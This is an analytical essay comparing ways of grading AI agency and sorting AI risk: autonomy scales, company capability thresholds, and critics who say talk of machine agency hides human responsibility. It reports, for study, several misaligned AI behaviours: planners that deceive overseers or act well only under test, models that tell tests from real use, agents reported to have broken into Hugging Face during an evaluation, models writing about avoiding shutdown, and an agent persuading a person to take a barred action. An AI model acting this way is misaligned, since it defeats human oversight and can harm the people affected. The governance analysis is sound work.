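Inherent risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level. A language model can state a falsehood even as a simple processor, and seven of the 14 values carry such a risk. Amplified risks grow with autonomy. Security is the clearest case. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code could open a breach they did not foresee. The two kinds of risk often combine. For example, a false statement can lead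 a multi-step agent to choose the wrong tool and then build further steps on the result.

In the remaining "countervailing" pattern, more autonomy brings both benefit and risk. This pattern covers the values of assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can help a user with more tasks, but it can also replace employees.

The paper's main claim is that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". The five countervailing values are compatible with this claim, since benefits can increase along with risks, but they mean it can't be read as a claim about harm on balance. In the paper's discussion of efficiency, for example, an accurate agent could save more time as its level rises, whereas an inaccurate one may leave a long chain of errors for someone to find and fix. Whether autonomy improves efficiency therefore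 depends on how capable the system is.

Their case is strongest for privacy, safety and security, where they explain how giving up control creates new ways for things to go wrong. It is weaker for some other values. For example, they mark the risks of humanlike behaviour, such as emotional dependence, as growing with autonomy, but their only explanation is that the most basic system already has these risks.

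Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because they find no clear benefit in them. They acknowledge that supporters of full autonomy hope to learn about human intelligence, offset human error and solve problems such as hunger, but reply that even AGI should remain under some human control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is good evidence for human checks, but it is less informative about a ladder of agency because the computers had almost no agency; they issued a warning, and people decided how to respond.

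### Four scores for one system

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four dimensions of agency separately: autonomy (A.0 to A.5), efficacy (E.0 to E.5), goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5) and generality (G.0 to G.5). *Nature* published a version of their work in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, with the same four dimensions. The grades here come from the 2025 version.

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change and on how much the environment matters to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine these two factors in a matrix. A simulated environment, such as a game, has controlled boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it handles objects directly, and some results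 may be irreversible.

| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The grade equals impact plus environment if constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments count as 0, 1 and 2. A system that only observes is an exception and always gets 0. One step towards the physical world therefore raises the grade as much as one step up in impact, so an agent with complete control of a simulation gets the same E.3 as a robot with a minor effect on a real room. The suggested measure of impact is empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, with intermediate impact starting at 0.33 and comprehensive impact at 0.67.

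Equal steps are convenient but hard to defend, and the authors describe the matrix as a rough guide to use before deployment. They suggest that later versions could add speed, scale and reversibility. The matrix also has a gap between its mediated and physical rows. Software that changes prices or moves money needs no human intermediary but touches no physical object, so it fits neither row as the authors define them. They mention a financial adviser that executes trades worth millions of dollars as an example of a high-impact system, but it has no obvious place in the matrix.

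They then draw up profiles of four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without human oversight, which gives it intermediate autonomy, but it can affect only the outcome of a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 covers many subjects and can influence the people who read its answers, though it relies on them to start each task and check the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can use a browser and other software to carry out longer sequences of actions, so it scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. Waymo's car must balance safety, speed and comfort in traffic, where its actions have physical consequences,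 but it can only drive. Its E.4 rating describes what the car could do to people and is separate from its safety record.

A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another because the dimensions have different causes. Autonomy depends largely on how much supervision people arrange, and efficacy depends largely on the tools and environment they provide. Goal complexity and generality depend more on what the system has learned to do. Developers can also change a system's profile without replacing the model. For example, adding memory lets an agent pursue goals for longer, and connecting the agent to other software can raise its efficacy.

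Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add the grades together, and a total would be misleading. AlphaGo would total 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 and Waymo's car 14. Claude and the car would look nearly equal, which would hide most of what a regulator needs to know, such as that the car can injure a pedestrian, while Claude's risks come from the text it can produce for thousands of purposes, including fraudulent emails. A total also lets high grades on some dimensions make up for a low grade on another. A hypothetical system with the top grade for autonomy, goal complexity and generality, but permission only to observe, would total 15 and outrank the car despite having no direct effect on anything. The grades also show only an order, so the step from A.3 to A.4 may not be as large as the step from G.3 to G.4.

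Grading each dimension of agency separately allows a different remedy for each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for an agent at autonomy level A.1 and continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, at A.4. Efficacy determines how thorough the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects whether anyone can verify the agent's work. A person can compare a short summary with one that a human wrote, but a long plan that trades several values against each other is much harder to judge. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough. The dimensions also interact, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

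### Whether generality and adaptability belong to agency

The scales disagree most sharply about generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make it one of their four dimensions. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from generality and from performance on a given task. Morris and colleagues treat generality as part of capability and grade autonomy separately. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Bent gives generality its own dimension or level.

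Generality is hard to exclude from a scale of agency because other criteria can include it under different names. Shavit and colleagues define goal complexity partly by how wide a range of goals a system could achieve. They also rate a system that plays any board game expertly higher on environmental complexity than one that plays only chess.

Evidence that broader systems cause more harm supports the view that harm grows with agency if generality counts as part of agency, but it supports the rival view, that harm grows with capability, if generality counts as part of capability. Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency do not include generality, so their argument is easier to test against the rival view than one based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, which do.

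Adaptability causes a similar problem, made worse because the word has two meanings. Shavit and colleagues use it for the ability to react to novel or unexpected circumstances, which human customer-service staff do better than rule-based software. Bent uses it for the capacity to improve with experience, and counts handling errors and surprises as part of autonomy. Bent grades a standard robot vacuum cleaner as having intermediate autonomy, because it can work alone and return to its charger when the battery runs low, but rates learning as its weakest dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate dimension for adaptability, although they expect agents with complex goals to adjust their strategies.

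It is also unclear whether adaptability increases or reduces harm. A system that can cope with an unusual request may avoid mistakes that a rigid one would make. But Shavit and colleagues warn that a more agentic system may find ways around fixed restrictions. If it is barred from taking an action itself, it could email a person and persuade them to take it. A scale that counts adaptability towards agency therefore includes a trait that could make accidents less likely and loss of control more likely.

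Unlike the others, Bent sets minimum requirements for calling a system an agent. The system must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and many recommenders do not qualify. These requirements help researchers understand what a paper means by "agent", but they would be a poor way to identify which systems can cause harm. The hospital algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, for example, would almost certainly not meet them.

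Researchers define "fully autonomous" differently. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reserve the top of their three-level scale for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a fully autonomous system performs all tasks without oversight or control. Mitchell and colleagues focus on writing and running code beyond predefined constraints. A program that wrote code to pursue a goal its user had set could be fully autonomous by this last definition but not by Adewumi and colleagues', so although both papers oppose fully autonomous AI, they oppose slightly different systems.

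### Turning a dimension into a rule

Some researchers would regulate a single characteristic, such as long-term planning, instead of grading whole systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

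They argue that if people can withhold a system's reward, and the system plans to maximise that reward, it has an incentive to deceive those people or escape their control when it has the opportunity. They extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, because a system that plans well enough could recognise that misbehaving in a test would deprive it of later opportunities, and so behave well until the test was over. Giving it a real opportunity to escape control would be more informative, but also dangerous.

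The main objection to this reasoning is that no evidence could justify lifting the ban. If good behaviour in a test proves nothing, developers have no obvious way to show that a planning system is safe, and society might give up useful systems indefinitely because of a theoretical argument. A defender can reply that the argument covers only systems capable enough to recognise a test, and that it allows other evidence, such as a proof about how a system works. Controls on resources also allow a government to act before anyone has built the system. This reply is reasonable for extreme risks, where one failure could be irreversible, but it makes the proposed rule depend on capability as well as agency, and therefore on what counts as "sufficiently capable".

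A regulator could instead look at what a system does once it exists. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) favours basing rules on how far an agent acts by itself over a series of actions, rather than on the computing power behind it. Such autonomy would be easier to observe in ordinary deployments, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, a capable planner's early actions could look harmless.

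Yoshua Bengio, one of Cohen's co-authors, went further the following year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. He and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly, so that the system would not be overconfident in one theory. Its answers could help human researchers, but it would have no goals of its own.

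Such a system could not run a sales campaign or book a journey, which are the kinds of tasks companies want agents to do. Bengio and colleagues answer that a Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build, by estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm so that software can block it if the risk is too high. This use makes the proposal more practical, but it assumes that agents will exist. The design alone would also not keep the system non-agentic. A user could repeatedly ask which action would most increase sales and connect the answers to software that carries them out, much as scaffolding turns a language model into an agent. A rule would therefore have to cover deployment as well as design.

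*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) seeks a middle way that keeps some of the benefits of limited agency. It proposes measuring and adjusting agency through a model's internal representations, which are its patterns of activity as it processes text. Regulators could then set different limits for different sectors and a ceiling to prevent risks to society as a whole, and insurers could charge more for more agentic systems. The three dimensions to be measured are independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity. None of the six scales in the table has a separate dimension for preference rigidity, which fits poorly with Shavit and colleagues' view that adaptability makes a system more agentic.

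## The argument for sorting risks by dangerous capability

Researchers who sort risks by capability start from the fact that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, or help a person cause one, without the ability to do so. They add that developers can test a model's abilities before releasing it and can set thresholds in advance for when to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all built safety policies on this reasoning, and Google DeepMind lists agency among the abilities to test.

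### Why ability comes first

The argument is most useful when a model lacks the ability in question. If making a biological weapon takes expertise that a model cannot supply, the developer does not have to predict who will use the model or which tools they will connect to it. A developer whose model can supply the expertise needs to know much more, because the ability causes harm only if someone uses it.

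Developers can also test a model's capabilities while they still control it. The company that trained the furniture shop's model took no part in the owner's decision to connect it to a mail account and a budget. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up all control over later deployments. If the company first tests the full extent of what the model can do, it can estimate the worst that any of those deployments could do.

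Some of the most feared catastrophes need little agency from the software. Someone who plans to spread a disease supplies the goal, the long-term plan and the laboratory work. A chatbot that answers their questions would score low on most of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, yet it might provide the one piece of knowledge the attacker lacked. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject the idea that more capable AI simply means greater danger, but they also accept that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

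### From a research proposal to company policy

In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed "dangerous capability evaluations" to test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" to test whether it tended to use its abilities harmfully. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security. Although the proposal covered both capability and propensity, companies have built their thresholds mainly on capability.

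According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began to publish such policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Every policy in METR's first comparison, from August 2024, used capability thresholds.

The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in three current documents: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

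| Company | Who receives the help | How much help counts | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (tier 2 of 3) | "novice actors" with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (known types of weapon) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Ability to "significantly help" them obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated |
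| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift" that adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

All three definitions describe what a person could do with the model's help, so they depend on the person and the other tools available as well as on the model. The baseline matters because AI keeps improving. If a company compared each new model with the best one already on sale, every release might seem to add only a little risk.

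Thresholds for automated AI research are harder to define. Google DeepMind's highest level is a model that "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective scale by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

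Google DeepMind's procedure shows how a threshold works in practice. The company traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimal set of capabilities it would need. Before the first external release, it runs "early warning evaluations", adding scaffolding and computing power to approximate the systems people are likely to build. It also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn staff before a model reaches the critical level. A model that reaches that critical level normally needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release.

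OpenAI's actions in 2026 are good evidence that a capability threshold can lead a company to restrict or delay its own work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

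The threshold was only part of OpenAI's reason for slowing down. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI cited both this incident and the early findings about Astra.

A threshold also does not force a company to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it recommends to the industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the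 weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Testing has also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, but found this increasingly hard to establish and the assessment more subjective than it would have liked. Companies can respond to such doubt by adding safeguards, as several did in 2025 when tests could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This makes the policy more cautious, but whether a model is treated as having reached the threshold then depends as much on the limits of the tests as on the model's abilities.

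### Agency as one more capability

Google DeepMind lists agency among the "cross-cutting capabilities" to evaluate, along with tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. OpenAI includes it in thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model at the critical level for hacking can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". A model can reach OpenAI's top tier for biological weapons by using connected equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory, combine autonomy with the ability to deceive and the potential for unauthorised action.

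Companies have tried treating autonomy as a separate risk. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) summarises the company's first framework, which gave autonomy its own risk area. The 2026 version does not, although it tracks whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. Anthropic once had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to spread and keep running without human help. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests and faster preparation, after concluding that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require its stronger safeguards.

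This history supports an argument that agency does not need a separate risk category. On this view, agency is the ability to complete long tasks without help, and evaluators can measure it like any other skill, for example by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It does no particular harm by itself, but becomes dangerous when it multiplies another ability, such as hacking. A developer should therefore test how well a model hacks with and without human guidance, rather than how agentic it is in general.

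The argument accounts for only part of agency, because being able to work alone is different from being allowed to. Testing the shop's model could not measure directness of impact, which depends on whether the owner will read the emails. Underspecification depends partly on how she words her instructions. Long-term planning fits the argument much better, because a model either can or cannot keep a complicated plan on course.

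Some current thresholds already depend on how a model is used as well as on what it can do. Anthropic labels its list "capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The same model could meet this threshold inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successors, but fall well short of it in a furniture shop. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating research requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". The company expects such acceleration to come from models integrated into workflows rather than from a model alone.

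### What the EU code separates

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of systemic risk, and groups affordances with other features of a model's release and use. Autonomy appears in two of these lists. The chapter counts the ability to operate autonomously as a capability, along with long-horizon planning and the use of tools. It puts the level of human oversight under affordances, along with access to tools and the number of users.

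The code therefore incorporates an important point from the agency view, that two deployments of one model can carry different risks because people supervise them differently. But it divides the components of agency among its lists rather than treating agency as a single category. Capability also remains a condition for coverage. The chapter covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, so it excludes a badly supervised agent built on a less capable model.

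A company can acknowledge all three sources and still decide mainly by capability. Google DeepMind considers propensities and affordances when it identifies risks, but it deems a model that reaches none of its thresholds acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. A model's tendencies and permissions mainly affect the decision once it has crossed a threshold. This is sensible if the tests are accurate, but if they understate what the model can do, its permissions may get little scrutiny.

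### Harms that capability describes poorly

No test for dangerous abilities would have flagged the American hospital algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. It did serious harm because a large hospital system relied on its predictions. Simple software can also do great damage quickly. In 2012, a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

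Defenders can reply that these policies are meant for catastrophes, and that other rules deal with other harms. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind considers the scale of a deployment when it judges the risk remaining after safeguards. This division is reasonable for a company deciding which models need protection against bioterrorists. It also means that sorting by capability applies only to catastrophic risks from advanced models, and that cases like the hospital's need some other scheme.

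Permissions are another difficulty for sorting risks by capability. Almost any program that can issue a delete command can erase a shop's customer records if someone gives it access. The skill is trivial, so nearly all the risk comes from the access. The best reply is that permission is harmless without the ability to use it, so developers should test models with powerful tools and plan for the worst case. OpenAI partly does this by treating the abilities it finds in a test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

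Planning for the worst case works well for advanced hacking, which few models can do, but badly for deleting records. Almost every model can delete records, so testing for that capability cannot distinguish a careful deployment from a reckless one. OpenAI relied heavily on permissions in its response to the events of summer 2026. It isolated software that ran code written by models, restricted internet access, and promised to revise its framework to better reflect "the environments in which they operate".

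These policies cover slow harm least well, because their thresholds mostly describe events. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses "arising from a single incident". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that the company's other framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Software that raised millions of rents by a few dollars each might never produce an incident. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a more extreme case in which people delegate so much to AI that humanity permanently loses its influence over the future without any sudden disaster.

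The policies cover some abilities that could lead to gradual harm. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly about rapid shifts in the balance of power. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of that framework, and the company now thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

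Defenders could add that an agency score would not solve the problem either, since no test before release can show how millions of people will change over several years. This is a fair reply, and it makes monitoring essential whichever way risks are sorted. But agency still gives a regulator some guidance about where to look. Two recommenders can predict what people will watch equally well, while only the one with the longer planning horizon gains much by changing viewers' tastes.

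## The argument that machine agency hides human responsibility

Suppose rain ruins several hundred indoor chairs that the furniture shop's campaign described as weatherproof. A newspaper could report that an AI agent misled shoppers. It could also report that the owner gave untested software her customer list and went on holiday, and that a company sold her the software for that purpose. Both reports would be accurate, but only the second identifies anyone who could have prevented the damage.

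In its strongest form, the critics' argument against machine agency starts with the choices people make before the software does anything. People choose its objective and its permissions, and they decide to deploy it. At each of these points a person could have prevented the harm. Software can't pay compensation or fear punishment, so any pressure to do better has to fall on people. Critics object that calling the software an agent directs attention to it and away from the people whom such pressure can affect.

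This argument applies even to complex or unpredictable software, because an owner who cannot tell what a system will do has more reason to keep it away from her customers. It also works better than an agency threshold or a capability test for the hospital algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, because people chose the algorithm's flawed measure of illness.

### Designers' control

*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) distinguishes a computational artefact from an AI system. The artefact is the program with any sensors and moving parts. The AI system also includes the people who launch, monitor and use the artefact, and the institutions around them. For example, a military drone may select its own targets, but people decide when to launch it, and its strike counts as an act of war only because governments interpret it as one. By this definition, the furniture shop's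 AI system includes the owner, even while she is on holiday.

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that artefacts can be autonomous in a limited sense. They imagine a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on fixed criteria. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose, while another picks the older company. They consider the second version more autonomous because it decides what to do while running, without human help. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help, but its author fixed every step in advance. This account resembles Chan and colleagues' underspecification and directness of impact. Johnson and Verdicchio describe AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying how.

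Johnson and Verdicchio object to what the public infers from the word "autonomous". People who don't know how computers work tend to think of free will, and conclude that the machine has interests of its own and that programming cannot control it. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that artefacts are unpredictable because people lack information about them. If a robot waters every garden in a neighbourhood, its owners may not know which garden it is in, but only because they haven't been watching it.

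Hardware and programming also limit what an artefact can do. A Roomba vacuum cleaner will not climb the walls because its designers gave it no parts for climbing. Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from other users but did not learn to use online banking. Better testing might have prevented the slurs. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the behaviour of artefacts is "in the control of the humans that design them".

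They use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions that make an AI system what it is. One example is Steve Omohundro's thought experiment in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it. They reply that the robot could do this only if someone had given it the means to detect and attack people, which chess doesn't require. Releasing such a robot would be a human act, so they reject the idea of a responsibility gap.

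This reply works well for machines with one purpose but is weaker for today's software agents. A browser and the ability to run code are general-purpose tools, so knowing that an agent has them rules out very little. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so through software alone. Johnson and Verdicchio also assumed that a robot would protect itself only if people instructed it to. The language-model experiments that Chan and colleagues cite are some evidence against this, because the models wrote about avoiding shutdown without any apparent instruction to do so.

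"Control" can mean the ability to limit a system or the ability to choose what it does within those limits. Designers can usually limit a system by withholding tools or refusing to release it, but they often cannot choose or foresee its particular actions. Being able to limit a system is enough to make someone responsible for releasing it. Johnson and Verdicchio can therefore be right about responsibility even where they overstate designers' control over behaviour.

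### Headlines, broken products and institutions

Daniel Leufer applied the idea of sociotechnical blindness to journalism on his website AI Myths (2020). In one of his examples, researchers had used machine learning to analyse a survey about which street images people found beautiful or ugly, and to edit the ugly ones. A headline about this work announced that AI could now design cities and asked whether to let it. Readers who believe that an AI produced the designs by itself are unlikely to ask who took part in the survey. This matters because, if most participants were young, white and middle class, the tool could further gentrification.

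Leufer also argues that talk of machine agency conceals human work. For example, companies gave voice assistants human-like characters while human reviewers listened to recordings to find out why the devices made mistakes. Some recordings contained conversations with doctors.

The same habit of speech has influenced proposals for new laws. Rachel Jang, who wrote the site's discussion of legal personality, describes a European Parliament proposal to explore treating robots that make autonomous decisions as "electronic persons" under the law. More than 150 European experts signed a letter against the proposal, partly because of concerns about liability, and the European Commission did not take the proposal up. Jang suspects that such a status would give companies a convenient way to avoid responsibility for systems they had designed. The episode supports the critics' fear, but it also shows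 that officials can resist such proposals.

Other critics think that talk of agency makes products that do not work seem more capable than they are. Chan and colleagues summarise a 2022 paper by Raji and others, which argues that deployed AI systems often fail. Some are not robust, some lack safety features, and some are built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance. Calling such a product an agent makes its defects look like decisions. If a police force buys software to identify criminals by their faces, the software's degree of agency is irrelevant, and the important question is why anyone sold or bought it. This criticism applies less to systems that work, because they can do harm by pursuing a bad objective effectively.

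Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise people and institutions without denying that AI works. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but still "normal". They contrast this view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

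Their current position gives even more weight to AI's potential. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to find out whether testing can also become faster. They criticise both AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and critics of the industry who rely mainly on slowing the technology. They regard alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and call society's resilience the most neglected part.

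Applied to harm, this reasoning suggests that a bank's checks on payments may matter as much as the model that requests the payments. But it gives little support for abandoning the word "agent". Kapoor and colleagues call the systems they test "AI agents" and want to measure how well such systems do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced in the team's first tests.

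### The 2026 expert panel

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 55% of the 29 respondents agreed and 17% strongly agreed, for a total of 21 people (72%). Another 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

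Amit Shah, chief executive of the software company Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" "a governance fiction" that enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that autonomy in engineering differs from autonomy in morality or law. He warned that saying agents "decide" makes it easier for companies and governments to escape responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management opposed treating agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high but thought it might be fine otherwise.

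The poll records the opinions of a small panel, not a count of failures. Panelists could also agree with the statement for different reasons. One expert might think that software cannot make decisions at all, while another might think that it can but that courts still need a person to hold liable. The statement was not about whether harm increases with agency. Chan and colleagues could agree with it, because they also reject any transfer of responsibility to software.

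The organisers recommended naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles notes a tension between these recommendations, because it is much easier to put a name on a form than to share responsibility fairly. The named person may be an employee who did not design the system and had little power to stop it. Insisting on human responsibility can therefore also protect the people who made the main decisions, if the wrong person is held responsible.

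### The reply from Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter a "somewhat prevalent" belief that developers fully control how their systems behave, and they quote Johnson and Verdicchio as an example. They accept that companies, regulators and developers should answer for harm, but see no conflict between this and machine agency. Employers can be liable for negligent hiring when their employees harm someone, even though the employees chose what to do. Chan and colleagues also want more attention paid to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to rush.

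The comparison with employment shows that one party can have agency while another is responsible. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a program, an employee can share the blame. In principle, this difference strengthens the case against the company, since nobody else can take responsibility. But the company may blame the program anyway, as the critics fear.

Chan and colleagues strongly agree with Leufer and with Johnson and Verdicchio that talk of AI agency can mystify the technology and obscure human labour, but they argue against denying machine agency. In their view, people who think that machines cannot possibly have agency will never accurately recognise when they are "giving up" their own. The shop's owner might regard the model as just a tool in both the draft and the campaign, and so fail to notice that she no longer sets the price of her chairs. *Agency in Humans and AI*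 (2026) takes a similar position. It says that AI systems already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate dangerous industrial processes, and argues that society needs to appreciate the distinctive risks of their agency.

A critic could reply that "the owner no longer approves prices" already describes the loss of control and also names the person who gave it up. This is a good reply for a single shop, but someone comparing thousands of deployments would still need a general term, not necessarily "agency", for what differs between them.

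### Three claims that critics often combine

Some critics claim that AI systems have no agency. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* reserves agency for beings that act with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on their own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. The Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 Harmful Myths About AI* similarly summarises Leufer's view that machine learning is a tool people use.

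Chan and colleagues answer this claim adequately for their purposes. They use "agency" to mean the four characteristics, and a system can reach a loosely specified goal without supervision even if it cannot reflect. Their argument about harm is no weaker if such systems lack agency in the Oxford institute's sense. Timaite and Castelle's objection is harder to answer, because redefining the word doesn't settle whether agency belongs to an individual system at all.

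A different claim is that systems do have some agency or autonomy, but that these words mislead people. Johnson and Verdicchio make this their main complaint about "autonomy", as does Chesterman. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, extends the complaint to AI vocabulary in general, which he thinks distorts understanding and misdirects public concern. His essay responds to President Trump's suggestion at the United Nations that frontier AI be called "super intelligence".

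The reply only partly answers this claim. Careful writers can separate agency from responsibility, but newspaper readers and company managers may not. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which people tended to hold developers morally responsible for what fictional AI robots did. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about real disputes, where a company has money at stake and a reason to blame its software. Chan and colleagues also warn that control can be lost without anyone noticing, so the word "tool" can mislead as well. Experiments are needed to find out which word misleads people more, since definitions cannot settle it.

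Someone might also think the word "agent" is harmless but useless for policy. A regulator could accept everything in the reply and still prefer rules about specific facts, such as who chose the objective and what the software can access. Bent's complaint that "agent" has lost its meaning gives the regulator another reason to avoid the word. The comparison with employers is irrelevant here, because it defends the word against the charge that it does harm, which this regulator doesn't make. The warning about loss of control gives the word a use but doesn't show that a law needs the word. A stronger answer would be evidence that the four characteristics predict harms that regulators would miss if they looked only at capability or at the people in charge.

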